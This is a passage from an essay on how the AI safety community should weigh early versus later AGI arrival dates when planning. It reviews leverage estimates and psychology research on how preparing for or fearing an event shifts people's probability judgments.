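MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are three to five times lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks far fewer people have values that would lead to a near-best future. Only the ratios between scenarios matter for comparing dates, and theirs are closer. Taylor values the future 1.29 times as highly in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill 1.54 times as highly, which they summarize as 30–50% more. They value the future 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one. The upper end of that range may be slightly too high, since Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 instead of 0.14, but correcting this wouldn't change the order of the scenarios.

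Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows about values and reflection. With only the rows on concentrated power and other catastrophes, the 2035 scenario would be ahead by about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for both values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection.

If the future is worth 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario, lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by 1.5 points in the 2027 one. Someone who could lower it by 1 point in 2035 but 2 points in 2027 would have more leverage in the early case. To decide what to work on, she also has to consider how likely each scenario is. If she thinks the 2035 scenario is two and a half times as likely, as middle arrival was in the invented example, she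 needs to lower the risk by 3.75 points in 2027 to match 1 point in 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once pass the break-even point and should concentrate on the early scenario. They conclude the opposite for funders. When time is short, the field lacks people more than money, and donors would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. In the 2035 scenario, donors could increase their spending gradually and might have a long period in which to pay for human-level AI systems to do safety research. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. But the same growth would shrink each person's share of the work, which is the main reason to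 think leverage is higher early on. As of October 2026, about 15 months remain until the end of 2027, so even direct workers would need to have something nearly ready.

MacAskill and Taylor give another answer for goals other than preventing AI takeover, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, or protecting public debate from AI-generated propaganda. Work on these goals is useful only if AI systems don't take over. MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely if AGI comes late, because more people will have worked on preventing it and progress will probably be slower at the critical moment. They can't tell whether work on the other goals would achieve more if AGI came early or late, because by 2045 the safety community would know more but would probably have less influence over whoever was building AGI. They tentatively recommend that people with these goals plan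 for AGI arriving at dates like 2045.

Some of the considerations could point the other way. MacAskill and Taylor note that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, which would make an early arrival less dangerous. In the older LessWrong thread, someone thought current methods were hard to make safe and so expected more success later. Before doing the calculation, MacAskill and Taylor had thought that the future would be better the later AGI came, but they changed their minds, largely because of China's possible lead. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make the early scenario come out best. A reader on LessWrong asked why the United States should be expected to lose its lead and thought they had left this premise almost unexplained. They do give reasons, including that China may learn to make its own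 advanced chips and may expand industrial production faster, but the probabilities they give for a Chinese lead are guesses.

A commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the note, suggested that the community neglects middle and late arrival, perhaps because of "social/systemic biases". This resembles the charge of motivated belief, except that it concerns how people spend their effort. A liking for urgent work could bias a planner's leverage estimates as well as her cost ratio.

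### What preparing too early costs

The most obvious drawback of giving early arrival extra weight is that planners give up slow work. In his essay for Forethought, Ord lists founding a research field, completing a doctorate and rising through a government department as things that may do a great deal of good but take years. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income and has since attracted more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe told Ord that he was trying to found a field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI was too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. These projects all succeeded, and a fair estimate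 of the value of slow work would also have to include projects that failed.

Preparing for an early date may not require giving up slow research. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people can hand unfinished research to AI systems once those systems can do research. Even an incomplete agenda would give the systems some direction, so people would rely less on the systems' own judgment about what to study. On this view, it can make sense to begin work that humans alone would need decades to finish. How much this helps depends on how well people will be able to direct such systems. It also doesn't apply to much of Ord's list, since someone partway through building a career in government can't hand that career to an AI system.

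An early planning date can also encourage people to compromise with whoever is in power. If AGI arrives in 2028, the current heads of companies and governments will probably make the important decisions, so a researcher may keep quiet about disagreements to stay on good terms with them. But if it arrives in 2035, other people may be in charge, and her silence won't have helped. Ord recommends being less willing to compromise in this way.

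A LessWrong commenter described a more serious version, in which Anthropic and other companies reason that AGI could come soon and that they should be among the leaders so they can build it safely, and then speed up the race. Someone replied that the companies would build AGI whatever their justification. Another reply pointed out that individuals still decide whether to work for these companies or fund them, and the argument about early AGI may persuade some of them. If so, planning for early AGI makes it slightly more likely, and none of the leverage calculations include this effect.

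People who plan for early AI can also lose credibility when the date passes without it. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of this did more to keep people away from early scenarios than to draw them in. Suppose someone correctly gives AI a 1% chance of arriving soon. In 99 cases out of 100 it won't, and in most of those the probability will seem in hindsight to have been practically zero. It is hard to ask a person to spend 20 years on work that will very likely look like a waste. The 2019 critic doubted that anyone could convincingly describe a pressure toward late dates. This fear is such a pressure, although it acts on what people choose to work on and not necessarily on what they believe. Cotton-Barratt also warned that if work on early AI grew large and gave the impression of confidence, and AI then didn't arrive on schedule, it could be harder to get attention for the likelier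 case of late AI. He thought planners could guard against this. Ord, writing eleven years later, expects some of that damage in 2027, when many people will remember the title of Kokotajlo's scenario.

### Hedging and betting

Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on early arrival. He does not object to hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. In the invented example, the best share of effort for early arrival was 49%, so a field that put in 20% would be ignoring leverage and one that put in 80% would be betting. If early leverage were 2 instead of 5, the best share would fall to about 28%, and a field that put in half its effort would also be betting. So people cannot tell hedging from betting by how much work goes into each scenario unless they also agree about leverage.

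Ord's evidence is that he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones, but appeals are a poor measure of effort. He also accepts part of the argument for early leverage, that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. In some cases, this gain is larger than what a slow project loses through the risk of finishing too late.

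In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who thought that work aimed at early AGI transfers well to later arrivals went further and argued that most people should focus on early arrival. Besides neglect and greater danger, he mentioned that it's easier to design work for a world that has changed less, and that people think about the near future more concretely and probably with less bias. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance within five years. Part of that gap comes from the different thresholds, since AI could automate its own research before it transforms the world. But on the commenter's figures, early arrival is likely enough that it would have come first in the example with a leverage of only about 2. His disagreement with Ord is therefore partly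 about how likely early arrival is, and agreeing on leverage wouldn't resolve it.

He added that the probabilities he states are closer to his own reading of the evidence than to his view after accounting for other experts' opinions. He reports them this way so that people don't mistake opinions he has absorbed from others for new evidence. Accounting for other experts widens his distribution and moves his median somewhat later, but it also raises his probability of a very early arrival. The counterargument he took most seriously was MacAskill and Taylor's, that much of the work should go into improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AGI comes late. He didn't accept either part but was very uncertain.

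### Whether good plans depend on dates

The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced AI, has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that most discussion of dates is a waste of time. In her view, the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and campaigning for a pause makes sense on almost any timeline. She argues that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people abandon projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They seemed to think that work counts only if it's complete by their median date, but a project can do good throughout its life, and AGI has an even chance of arriving after the median. She also thinks people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a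 game, and that the discussion frightens newcomers without helping them act.

One respondent agreed that people plan too much around a median and should use the whole distribution. But he thought narrower estimates would help with many decisions, and that careful forecasts had already made people in government pay attention to AGI. The campaigner answered that forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble about dates instead of facing the evidence of danger. The respondent replied that this happens only sometimes, and that a specific forecast can help people who vaguely regard AGI as inevitable and therefore do nothing. Published forecasting models also sometimes give later dates than those people mention at AI companies and parties in the San Francisco Bay Area.

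The value of campaigning for a pause may depend unusually little on when AGI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note gives examples of choices for which timing matters more. Talking to high-school students about AI safety and supporting junior politicians who may one day hold senior office are both worth much less if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. Building up AI safety research in China takes long enough that it mainly helps if AGI arrives later. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AGI is close.

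Even for choices like these, small changes in a forecast may matter less than the attention they get. Suppose the researcher in the invented example lowers her credence in early arrival from 20% to 16% and divides the difference proportionally between the other two possibilities. The best share of effort for early arrival falls from 49% to 42%. A foundation with a hundred grants might move seven of them. The researcher can hold only one job, and at 16% the products for early and middle arrival are almost equal, so either job would do about as much good. She would lose more by changing jobs every time her estimate crossed the point where the products are equal than by staying in the slightly worse job.

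## Experiments and forecasting records on how preparation and probability get mixed

The calculations so far start from the researcher's 20% credence and assume that her planning doesn't change it. But once she has chosen 2028 as her planning date, she spends most of her working day writing emergency procedures for that year and interviewing people who could carry them out. The participants in the experiments below were mostly students or internet volunteers doing short tasks, and none of them worked under an assumption for years. Their answers still give some idea of whether preparing for an event makes people think it more likely, and of how probable people think an event is when told it can happen.

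### Treating an event as if it will happen

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, describes two experiments with undergraduates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get a place in a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in their predictions of its season record. Planning for early AGI might similarly change a planner's answer when she is asked whether AGI will arrive by 2028, but not her median estimate of when it will arrive.

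Hearing which candidate to imagine gave the students no information about the race, so it shouldn't have affected their forecasts. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people then see causes leading up to it. Carroll had some students explain the imagined event as well, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

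Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and explained it differently. He argued that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume it is true, then check how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. Any task that makes them do this raises their confidence in it relative to the alternatives. This temporary assumption is close to acceptance. Koehler thinks it changes how people frame the problem, how they judge evidence and what they look for. The researcher might start to wonder which company will build AGI in 2028 instead of when anybody will. She might count an impressive new model as evidence for AGI in 2028 even though it would fit an arrival in 2036 equally well, and read more about fast routes to AGI than about possible delays.

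If Carroll is right, planning for early AGI makes it seem more likely mainly through vivid stories, so a planner who merely enters "2028" in a budget should be fairly safe. Koehler's view implies that the budget is a risk too, in which case she might protect herself by occasionally working through an arrival in 2040 in the same detail.

Carroll compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so his experiment doesn't show what they would have thought if they had imagined nothing. Hirt and Markman, summarizing later research, write that people who imagine or explain a future event consistently give it a higher probability than people who haven't. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the effect for personal events too, such as winning a contest or being arrested. Repeating the exercise can strengthen the effect, so someone who thinks every day about AGI arriving in 2028 may come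 to believe it is more likely just from imagining it so often.

Some of the rise may be justified in her case. If she discovers while writing the procedures that an obstacle to early AGI is smaller than she had thought, she should raise her credence. But planning can also reveal obstacles she had overlooked. If nearly all of an organization's planners become more confident in their planning date and can't name what they learned, the organization has reason to suspect drift.

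Drift could also reinforce itself. In the invented example of leverage weighting, raising the credence in early arrival from 20% to 25% raises the best share of effort for it from 49% to 56%, so the planner would spend more time thinking about 2028. Whether this happens to real planners is unknown, because a change that follows a single task might fade by the next day or build up over years. An organization could test this cheaply by randomly assigning some teams to plan for 2028 and others for 2036, then privately asking everyone for their credences at the start and once a year afterwards.

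### Whether dangerous events seem more likely

People who prepare for early AGI usually also think it would be dangerous, and the danger might raise their credence even if the planning doesn't. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed evidence that people's estimates depend on the consequences of a mistake. In one of the experiments, by Weber and Denis Hilton, participants put numbers on phrases such as "a slight chance". Most gave a slight chance of an upset stomach a higher number than a slight chance of skin cancer, because upset stomachs are common. But among people who thought themselves equally prone to both, skin cancer got the higher number. Weber argues that someone who underestimates the cancer risk may skip checks that would have saved her life, while overestimating it leads to some unnecessary checks and then relief. On this account, people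 start from the phrase's usual meaning and then consider other values, more of them higher than lower.

A person's role can have the same effect. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) showed people several estimates of a used car's price and asked for its true value. Some participants acted for the buyer and others for the seller. The buyer's agents gave more weight to the low estimates and the seller's agents to the high ones, even though nobody had been asked for an offer. Weber illustrates their model with a Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. If the mechanic's opinion gets a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's 0.3, the weighted average is $2,150. A buyer who moves a quarter of the $500 gap toward the lower figure arrives at $2,025, and a seller who moves the same amount toward the higher figure arrives at $2,275.

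Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one expects AGI in 2030 and the other in 2040. If she dreads being late and treats dates as Weber's buyer treats prices, her honest estimate will be mid-2032 instead of 2035. Someone who dreads wasting years on a false alarm will estimate mid-2037. Neither would notice that her fear had shifted her estimate, and both might then allow for the same fear again when choosing a planning date.

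In *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) was not convinced by the evidence from vague words. Fischer and Jungermann had found the opposite of Weber and Hilton's result, with lower numbers for more severe outcomes. A phrase's meaning can also change with its subject without distorting anyone's view of the risk, just as "a few" marbles from a large tray are more than "a few" from a small one. So in his first study, Harris showed people the probability as a picture of an orchard made up of 2,236 colored cells, each standing for an apple tree. They estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. Some participants were told the bad apples were sour, and others that they were fatally poisonous. Everyone saw the same three pictures, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, half, or more than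 90% of the orchard, and nobody had time to count the trees.

Harris ran seven such studies online, and participants took two to three minutes on average. The sizes in the last column are calculated from his test statistics.

| Study | Scenario | People analyzed | Effect on the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | About 5 percentage points higher for poison |
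| 2 | The same | 100 | About 3 points higher for poison |
| 3 | The same, with other colors and proportions | 227 | About 3 points higher for poison |
| 4 | A bomb that may fall on a city or on empty fields | 61 | No detectable difference |
| 5 | The same, with a grid over the map | 110 | No detectable difference |
| 6 | Poisonous apples, with or without a decision for the farmer to make | 192 | About 3 points higher with a decision |
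| 7 | Aircraft debris over a town or a wasteland, with or without a decision | 205 | Higher for the town, but only with a decision |

The bomb studies puzzled Harris at first. He then noticed that the plane in the story had to drop its bomb whatever anyone estimated, while the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. An estimate that is too low does harm only if somebody relies on it. In the sixth study, everyone read about poisonous apples. Half were told that the farmer could do nothing more, and half that he wanted their estimate to help him decide about an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting the girl. The second group gave higher estimates, except where nearly all the trees were bad. The scenario in the seventh study was the Royal Air Force choosing a training site. The test for whether severity matters more when there is a decision to make fell short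 of significance, though the overall pattern of averages fitted Harris's prediction. He didn't think fear could explain the results, because people are usually more afraid of what they can't control, and the estimates were higher where somebody could still act.

Harris, Corner and Hahn published five of these studies in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009), leaving out the two with the bomb. They conclude that an event's severity doesn't in itself distort people's probability estimates. On their account, people know their estimates may be wrong and lean toward the safer mistake when the estimate matters.

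The researcher can't prevent AGI, but decisions depend on her estimate, as they did for the people who advised the farmer. If the effect carries over, she would be expected to give a higher probability for 2028 in a planning meeting than in casual conversation with a stranger. The typical difference was small, at 3 points. Harris's answer scale went up in steps of 5%, so this is equivalent to three people in five choosing one step higher. It would raise her 20% to 23%. The effect could be larger for AGI, because there is no picture to look at and much more room for error. It could also be smaller in people who estimate probabilities for a living and know about this bias.

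These experiments can't show whether the participants believed the poisonous apples were more common or only reported a higher number to be on the safe side. The distinction matters because a farmer who doesn't know that an estimate is already padded will count the danger twice.

### Having a stake in the outcome

The charge of motivated belief is that people believe what benefits them, so experiments on hope matter as much as those on fear. Harris ran four more studies with the same kind of picture but made the uncertain outcome a good one, and none showed an effect. He also cites Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), who collected about 1,300 probability judgments and found that only 30% rated good outcomes as more likely than neutral ones. In older experiments, people predicted whether they would draw a marked card from a deck, and more of them said yes if the card would win them something. But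 according to later work by Windschitl and colleagues, these people were guessing hopefully while their probability estimates stayed realistic. A safety researcher asked to name the year AGI will arrive might guess the same way, which is a reason to ask her for a probability instead.

Group loyalty may influence predictions more than hope does. Price (2000) divided people into two teams and asked how likely a member of one team was to throw a dart closer to the bullseye than a member of the other. People favored their own team. Harris attributes this to their wish to think well of their group, which he distinguishes from a general tendency to expect what one wants. People in AI safety may similarly favor forecasts from their own circle, whether or not they want AGI to arrive early.

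In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) argued that having a stake in an event makes people agitated, and that they mistake the agitation for a sign that the event is likely. Good and bad events would then both seem more probable than neutral ones, and the theory would apply to almost everyone in the field. Four studies, including one with soccer fans, appeared to support it. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, couldn't reproduce the results, and their combined analysis favored no effect. The theory is therefore poor evidence that safety researchers overestimate the chance of early AGI because they care so much about it.

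There is also evidence that fear makes people expect too little harm. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies mostly examined good outcomes, whereas people outside the laboratory seem to deceive themselves mainly about bad ones. The researchers threatened participants with electric shocks or the loss of money. Neuroscience News' *Anxiety Drives Wishful Thinking to Risky Levels* reports that the participants, who numbered over 1,700, were worse at recognizing patterns that signaled a bad outcome. Rewarding them for accuracy had mixed results.

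This result may differ from Harris's because his participants were estimating a danger to a child in a story, while Engelmann's were going to receive the shock themselves and could feel better by believing it was unlikely. A safety researcher is in both situations, since she gives advice that others will rely on and will also have to live in the world that AGI brings about. Advising others may raise her credence in early AGI, and being affected herself may lower it. Using these experiments to show that the field leans early would require explaining why the second effect is weaker. Nobody has measured either effect in people who forecast AI.

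### Caution without a biased belief

A strong tendency to prepare for early AGI can look like evidence of a strong belief in it. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object to the same inference in evolutionary psychology. Error management theory holds that if one kind of mistake regularly did our ancestors more harm than another, natural selection favored a bias toward the less harmful mistake. McKay and Efferson accept this for biases in behavior, but proponents of the theory often present it as an explanation of biased beliefs. Two proponents, Haselton and Nettle, define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a researcher who prepares as if AGI were coming in 2028 believes that it is, whatever probability they assign to it.

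McKay and Efferson give the example of the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. A missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he approaches any woman he thinks has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach all of them and get slapped 98% of the time. His beliefs are accurate, though an onlooker might think him deluded.

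Haselton and Nettle infer that a habit of hearing approaching sounds as closer than they are would be useful, because it is better to be ready slightly early than slightly late. McKay and Efferson reply that an accurate estimate would be better still, and that when to act on it is "a separate issue entirely". Suppose a listener wants three seconds to spare and correctly estimates that the source of a sound will reach her in ten seconds. She moves after seven. If a bias made her estimate seven seconds instead, she would move after four, unless she also dropped her safety margin.

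A biased belief can still be useful if something prevents people from having an accurate one. McKay and Efferson mention that accurate beliefs might take too much brainpower. If people can't avoid misjudging when AGI will arrive, it is better for them to expect it too early than too late. One could use this argument to defend an organization's drift from planning for early AGI to believing in it. Some employees may be unable to work hard toward a date they consider unlikely, and it might be better for them to believe AGI will arrive in 2028 than to be unprepared. But they would also rely on that belief outside work and give the wrong forecast to anyone who asked. The argument also fails if employees can learn to treat the date as a working assumption, as people in civil defense do when they rehearse for disasters they don't expect.

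McKay and Efferson show that an observer can infer little from cautious behavior. In their model, a decision maker becomes more cautious if she thinks the bad case is more likely, if she thinks the worse mistake is more harmful than she had supposed, or if she becomes more confident that one mistake is worse than the other. She can even become more cautious while thinking the bad case less likely, if the other two factors rise enough. A safety organization that brings its planning date forward by a year may therefore have changed its forecast, or it may only have noticed that it has no emergency procedures.

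An experiment can detect a biased belief only if biased and unbiased people would act differently in it. McKay and Efferson think that an experiment by Wilke and Barrett (2009) did not meet this condition. Participants guessed whether a search for fruit or another resource would succeed, and they tended to expect successes to come in streaks, although the computer had in effect tossed a fair coin each time. Both kinds of wrong guess had the same effect on earnings, which removed one complication. But every way of guessing a fair coin earns the same on average, so someone who knew there were no streaks had no reason to guess differently. For the same reason, the researcher's emergency procedures are a poor test of her credence if she would write them at 5% as well as at 50%.

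### What listeners make of "can" and "possible"

Suppose the researcher has kept her credence at 20% and says, truthfully, that AGI could arrive in 2028. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that speakers use "can" for extreme outcomes, but listeners take those outcomes to be probable. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková told people about a sample of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked which duration was certain and which was possible. People chose low values for "certain" and high values for "possible", often the maximum, even though few batteries lasted that long.

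The choice makes sense for the speaker. Every battery lasts at least an hour and a half, so a buyer can count on that much, and the maximum tells her how good a battery can get. Someone who warns about AGI has a similar reason to mention the early end of her distribution, since it shows how little time there might be. But her listener, unlike the participants in the battery experiment, hasn't seen the distribution. He hears a single year and has to guess whether it is from the early end or the middle.

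The word "unlikely" can also mislead listeners, but in the opposite direction. Juanchich and colleagues write that it usually conveys a probability of 10% to 40%, which would fit the researcher's 20%. But when people are shown a range of outcomes and asked to complete a sentence about an unlikely one, they tend to choose a value beyond any that occurred. So if she says that AGI is unlikely by 2028, some listeners may think she means it has practically no chance of happening by then, and wonder why she is preparing for it.

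Listeners may be especially likely to overestimate the probability of what a warning describes. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports five experiments with statements about cosmetics, drugs and other products. Participants thought that harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the products' intended benefits. Weber and Hilton's listeners likewise gave "a slight chance" of cancer a higher number once the frequency of cancer was set aside. Politeness may add to this effect. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), whom Harris discusses, observed that people often say "possibly" to soften bad news, such as when they tell someone that his bad breath is possibly why others avoid him, and that listeners take it to mean "probably". If a scientist says gently that AGI might possibly arrive in 2028, listeners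 could also hear "probably", even if she meant "possibly".

Numbers convey probabilities more clearly than words do. In the studies that Weber reviews, people most often took "likely" to mean about 80%, but their readings ranged from 50% to 99%. They also adjusted their readings to what they already knew, so "likely" rain meant a higher probability in London than in Cairo. AGI has no past frequency to adjust to, and listeners bring their own expectations. An enthusiast and a skeptic could both correctly report that a speaker called AGI "likely" but have very different probabilities in mind.

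These studies support the explanation that early dates are often misread, since what speakers mean and what listeners understand differ even in statements about batteries and face cream, where nobody is advocating for a cause. The studies don't show how large this gap is for AGI. It may be smaller for readers who have followed the field for years and learned what its members mean by "could", since participants saw each statement only once. It may be larger for people who hear an early date on the news and never learn that it came with a probability.

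### Forecasts that people use

Weather forecasters publish probabilities every day, so researchers can check them against what happened. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked about 14 months of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States. In forecasts for the next few days, stated chances between 40% and 90% were about right, but low chances were too high, and the forecasts as a whole overstated the chance of rain. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), it rained only about 5% of the time when the channel gave a 20% chance. Silver reports that viewers blame forecasters for unexpected rain but don't complain about unexpected sunshine.

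Overstating the chance of rain protected the channel but could mislead viewers. A viewer who wants to cancel her picnic only if the chance of rain is at least 15% would cancel on hearing "20%", even though the true figure was 5%. She would have been better off weighing the true figure against how much she minds getting wet. After a few dozen dry days with a forecast of 20%, she would start to discount the forecast, but nobody gets this kind of practice with AGI dates.

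People can exaggerate forecasts for reasons other than protecting themselves. Harris notes that weather forecasters have overestimated the probability of severe weather, but severe weather is also rare, and people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare events whether or not they are dangerous. The same problem would affect a comparison of AGI forecasts with forecasts of ordinary technology, since people might overestimate the chance of AGI by 2028 for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

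Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008) found that macroeconomic forecasters mostly stopped looking irrational once the tests allowed for errors in one direction having worse consequences than errors in the other. This doesn't prove that the unequal consequences caused the bias in the forecasts, because nobody assigned them to the forecasters. Lawrence and O'Connor (2005), whom Harris cites, did assign them in an experiment with business data, and people's forecasts changed accordingly. So people do shift a stated forecast toward the less harmful mistake when they know which one it is. A safety researcher who gives her planning date when asked for a forecast may be doing the same thing, perhaps without realizing that her audience wants something else.

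During the 2009 influenza pandemic, British planners prepared for a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible outcome that hospitals and emergency services should be able to handle. In July this planning figure was 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and newspapers put it in their headlines. Officials lowered it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as data came in. Fewer than 500 people had died by the time Deirdre Hine completed her official review of the response in 2010. Hine found that ministers and officials had expected more certainty from the modeling than it could give early in the outbreak, when there was little data.

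As a forecast, 65,000 was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, but it may have been a reasonable planning figure, depending on how probable such an outbreak was in July and how much harm being unprepared would have done. The headlines included neither piece of information, so readers could see only that the number kept falling. It would have fallen whether officials had panicked in July and calmed down by October or had planned sensibly for a bad outcome that the data then ruled out.

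## What safety organizations and researchers have said they assume and believe

People who publish an early date for AGI can avoid the confusion of 2009 by also saying how likely they think that date is and what they are using the date for. Some people in the field have done this carefully. Others have named a date without a probability, or written "could" without saying how likely they meant. The dates also refer to different kinds of AI, so two people who both name 2027 may expect different things.

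### A foundation's 10%

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10% in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would probably qualify if it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. But it might also qualify by greatly speeding up a few important areas of science while remaining worse than people at much else, so the threshold is lower than the one for AGI.

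Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at an estimate of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Beyond that, he thought the only defensible position was "one of very high uncertainty". His companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

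The foundation's priorities depended partly on Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area, but with less priority. Philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, so he considered a 20-year timeline urgent. He had also long suspected that technical safety work would be wasted because AI's methods would have changed completely by the time it mattered. This objection was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He judged that the stakes more than made up for there being only a 10% chance that the work would matter in that time. He multiplied the stakes by the probability, as the researcher does with leverage, and did not raise the probability because the stakes were high.

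Karnofsky also considered biases in both directions. People who answer surveys about AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, which would make their dates too early. But they may also extrapolate from past progress without noticing how quickly money and people were entering the field, which would make their dates too late. He trusted the surveys little and relied mostly on long conversations with three technical advisers who were his friends, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky warned that the three weren't a representative sample of researchers and that he couldn't document most of what had persuaded him. Readers could therefore see what he believed and how he used that belief, but they couldn't check whether it was sound. The critic of 2019 complained about the same problem at an AI organization that kept its reasons secret.

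Karnofsky's 20-year period ends in May 2036. Ord now puts the chance of transformative AI by then at a little less than 50%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of his own milestone by then at more than 50%. If either is roughly right, the foundation's 10% was cautious, although Karnofsky offered it only as a minimum.

The foundation put more senior staff time into AI risk that year than into any other focus area, and Karnofsky called this a "bet". He planned to review it formally after about a year. Such a review offers some protection against drift, because planners can check whether they still hold the credence they started with.

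### Assuming a familiar world

In November 2016, an alignment researcher argued for a different planning assumption, about how people will build AGI rather than when. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to.) He proposed that the field concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which people would build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought this had a reasonable chance of happening, more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a "significant chance" of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

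Much of his argument would have worked at almost any probability above a few percent. Researchers could start on prosaic AGI immediately because they already knew roughly what the code would look like. He also calculated how much they could lose by not knowing the details. Suppose there are four equally likely designs for AGI, each needing a completely different safety method. A researcher who picks one at random has a 25% chance of working on the right one, so knowing the design in advance would make her at most four times as productive, which is a real gain but not enough to justify waiting ten years.

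He guessed that an hour of alignment work was about ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. With that multiplier, probability times importance is greater for early arrival whenever its probability exceeds one in eleven. Someone who thought early arrival only 15% likely would therefore put most of her effort into preparing for it.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy introduced the term "nearcasting" for reasoning from this kind of assumption. It means answering strategic questions about transformative AI as if it will arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", such as estimating who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the result of the real one. He made the assumption without claiming that transformative AI was near. He wrote that it might be "some indeterminate number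 of decades" away, and that this made strategy so hard to discuss.

His own nearcast was about an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without worrying that a less careful competitor will overtake it. He chose an early arrival partly because it is the easiest to picture in detail and partly because it would leave people the least time to think. He also hoped that strategists would repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions changed.

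He assumed that the world would have barely changed when a company was a year away from transformative AI. That would require an extremely abrupt transition, and he expected a less abrupt one. He also thought any nearcast would look "pretty silly" in some respects afterwards. So he accepted the assumption in Bratman's sense, rather than believing it.

Nearcasts are easy to misread. Karnofsky said he would write in the present tense and leave out most caveats, so that "the alignment problem is difficult" would be short for "the alignment problem is difficult in the picture I find easiest to imagine". Someone who skipped the introduction, or read only a quoted sentence, would take the shorthand for a claim about the world. Writing a nearcast could also lead the writer to expect the world it describes, since it is a much more elaborate version of what Carroll's students did when he asked them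 to imagine an election result. No one has tested whether this happens.

### Planners who did expect 2027

At the end of 2024, a researcher who had led workshops on how to prepare for early AGI published the advice that he and about 50 participants had put together. He defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that people did in 2022. He opened by saying that AGI in three years was "my median expectation", and later wrote that he would assume a median of 2027 and not argue for it. So 2027 was his actual estimate as well as his working assumption.

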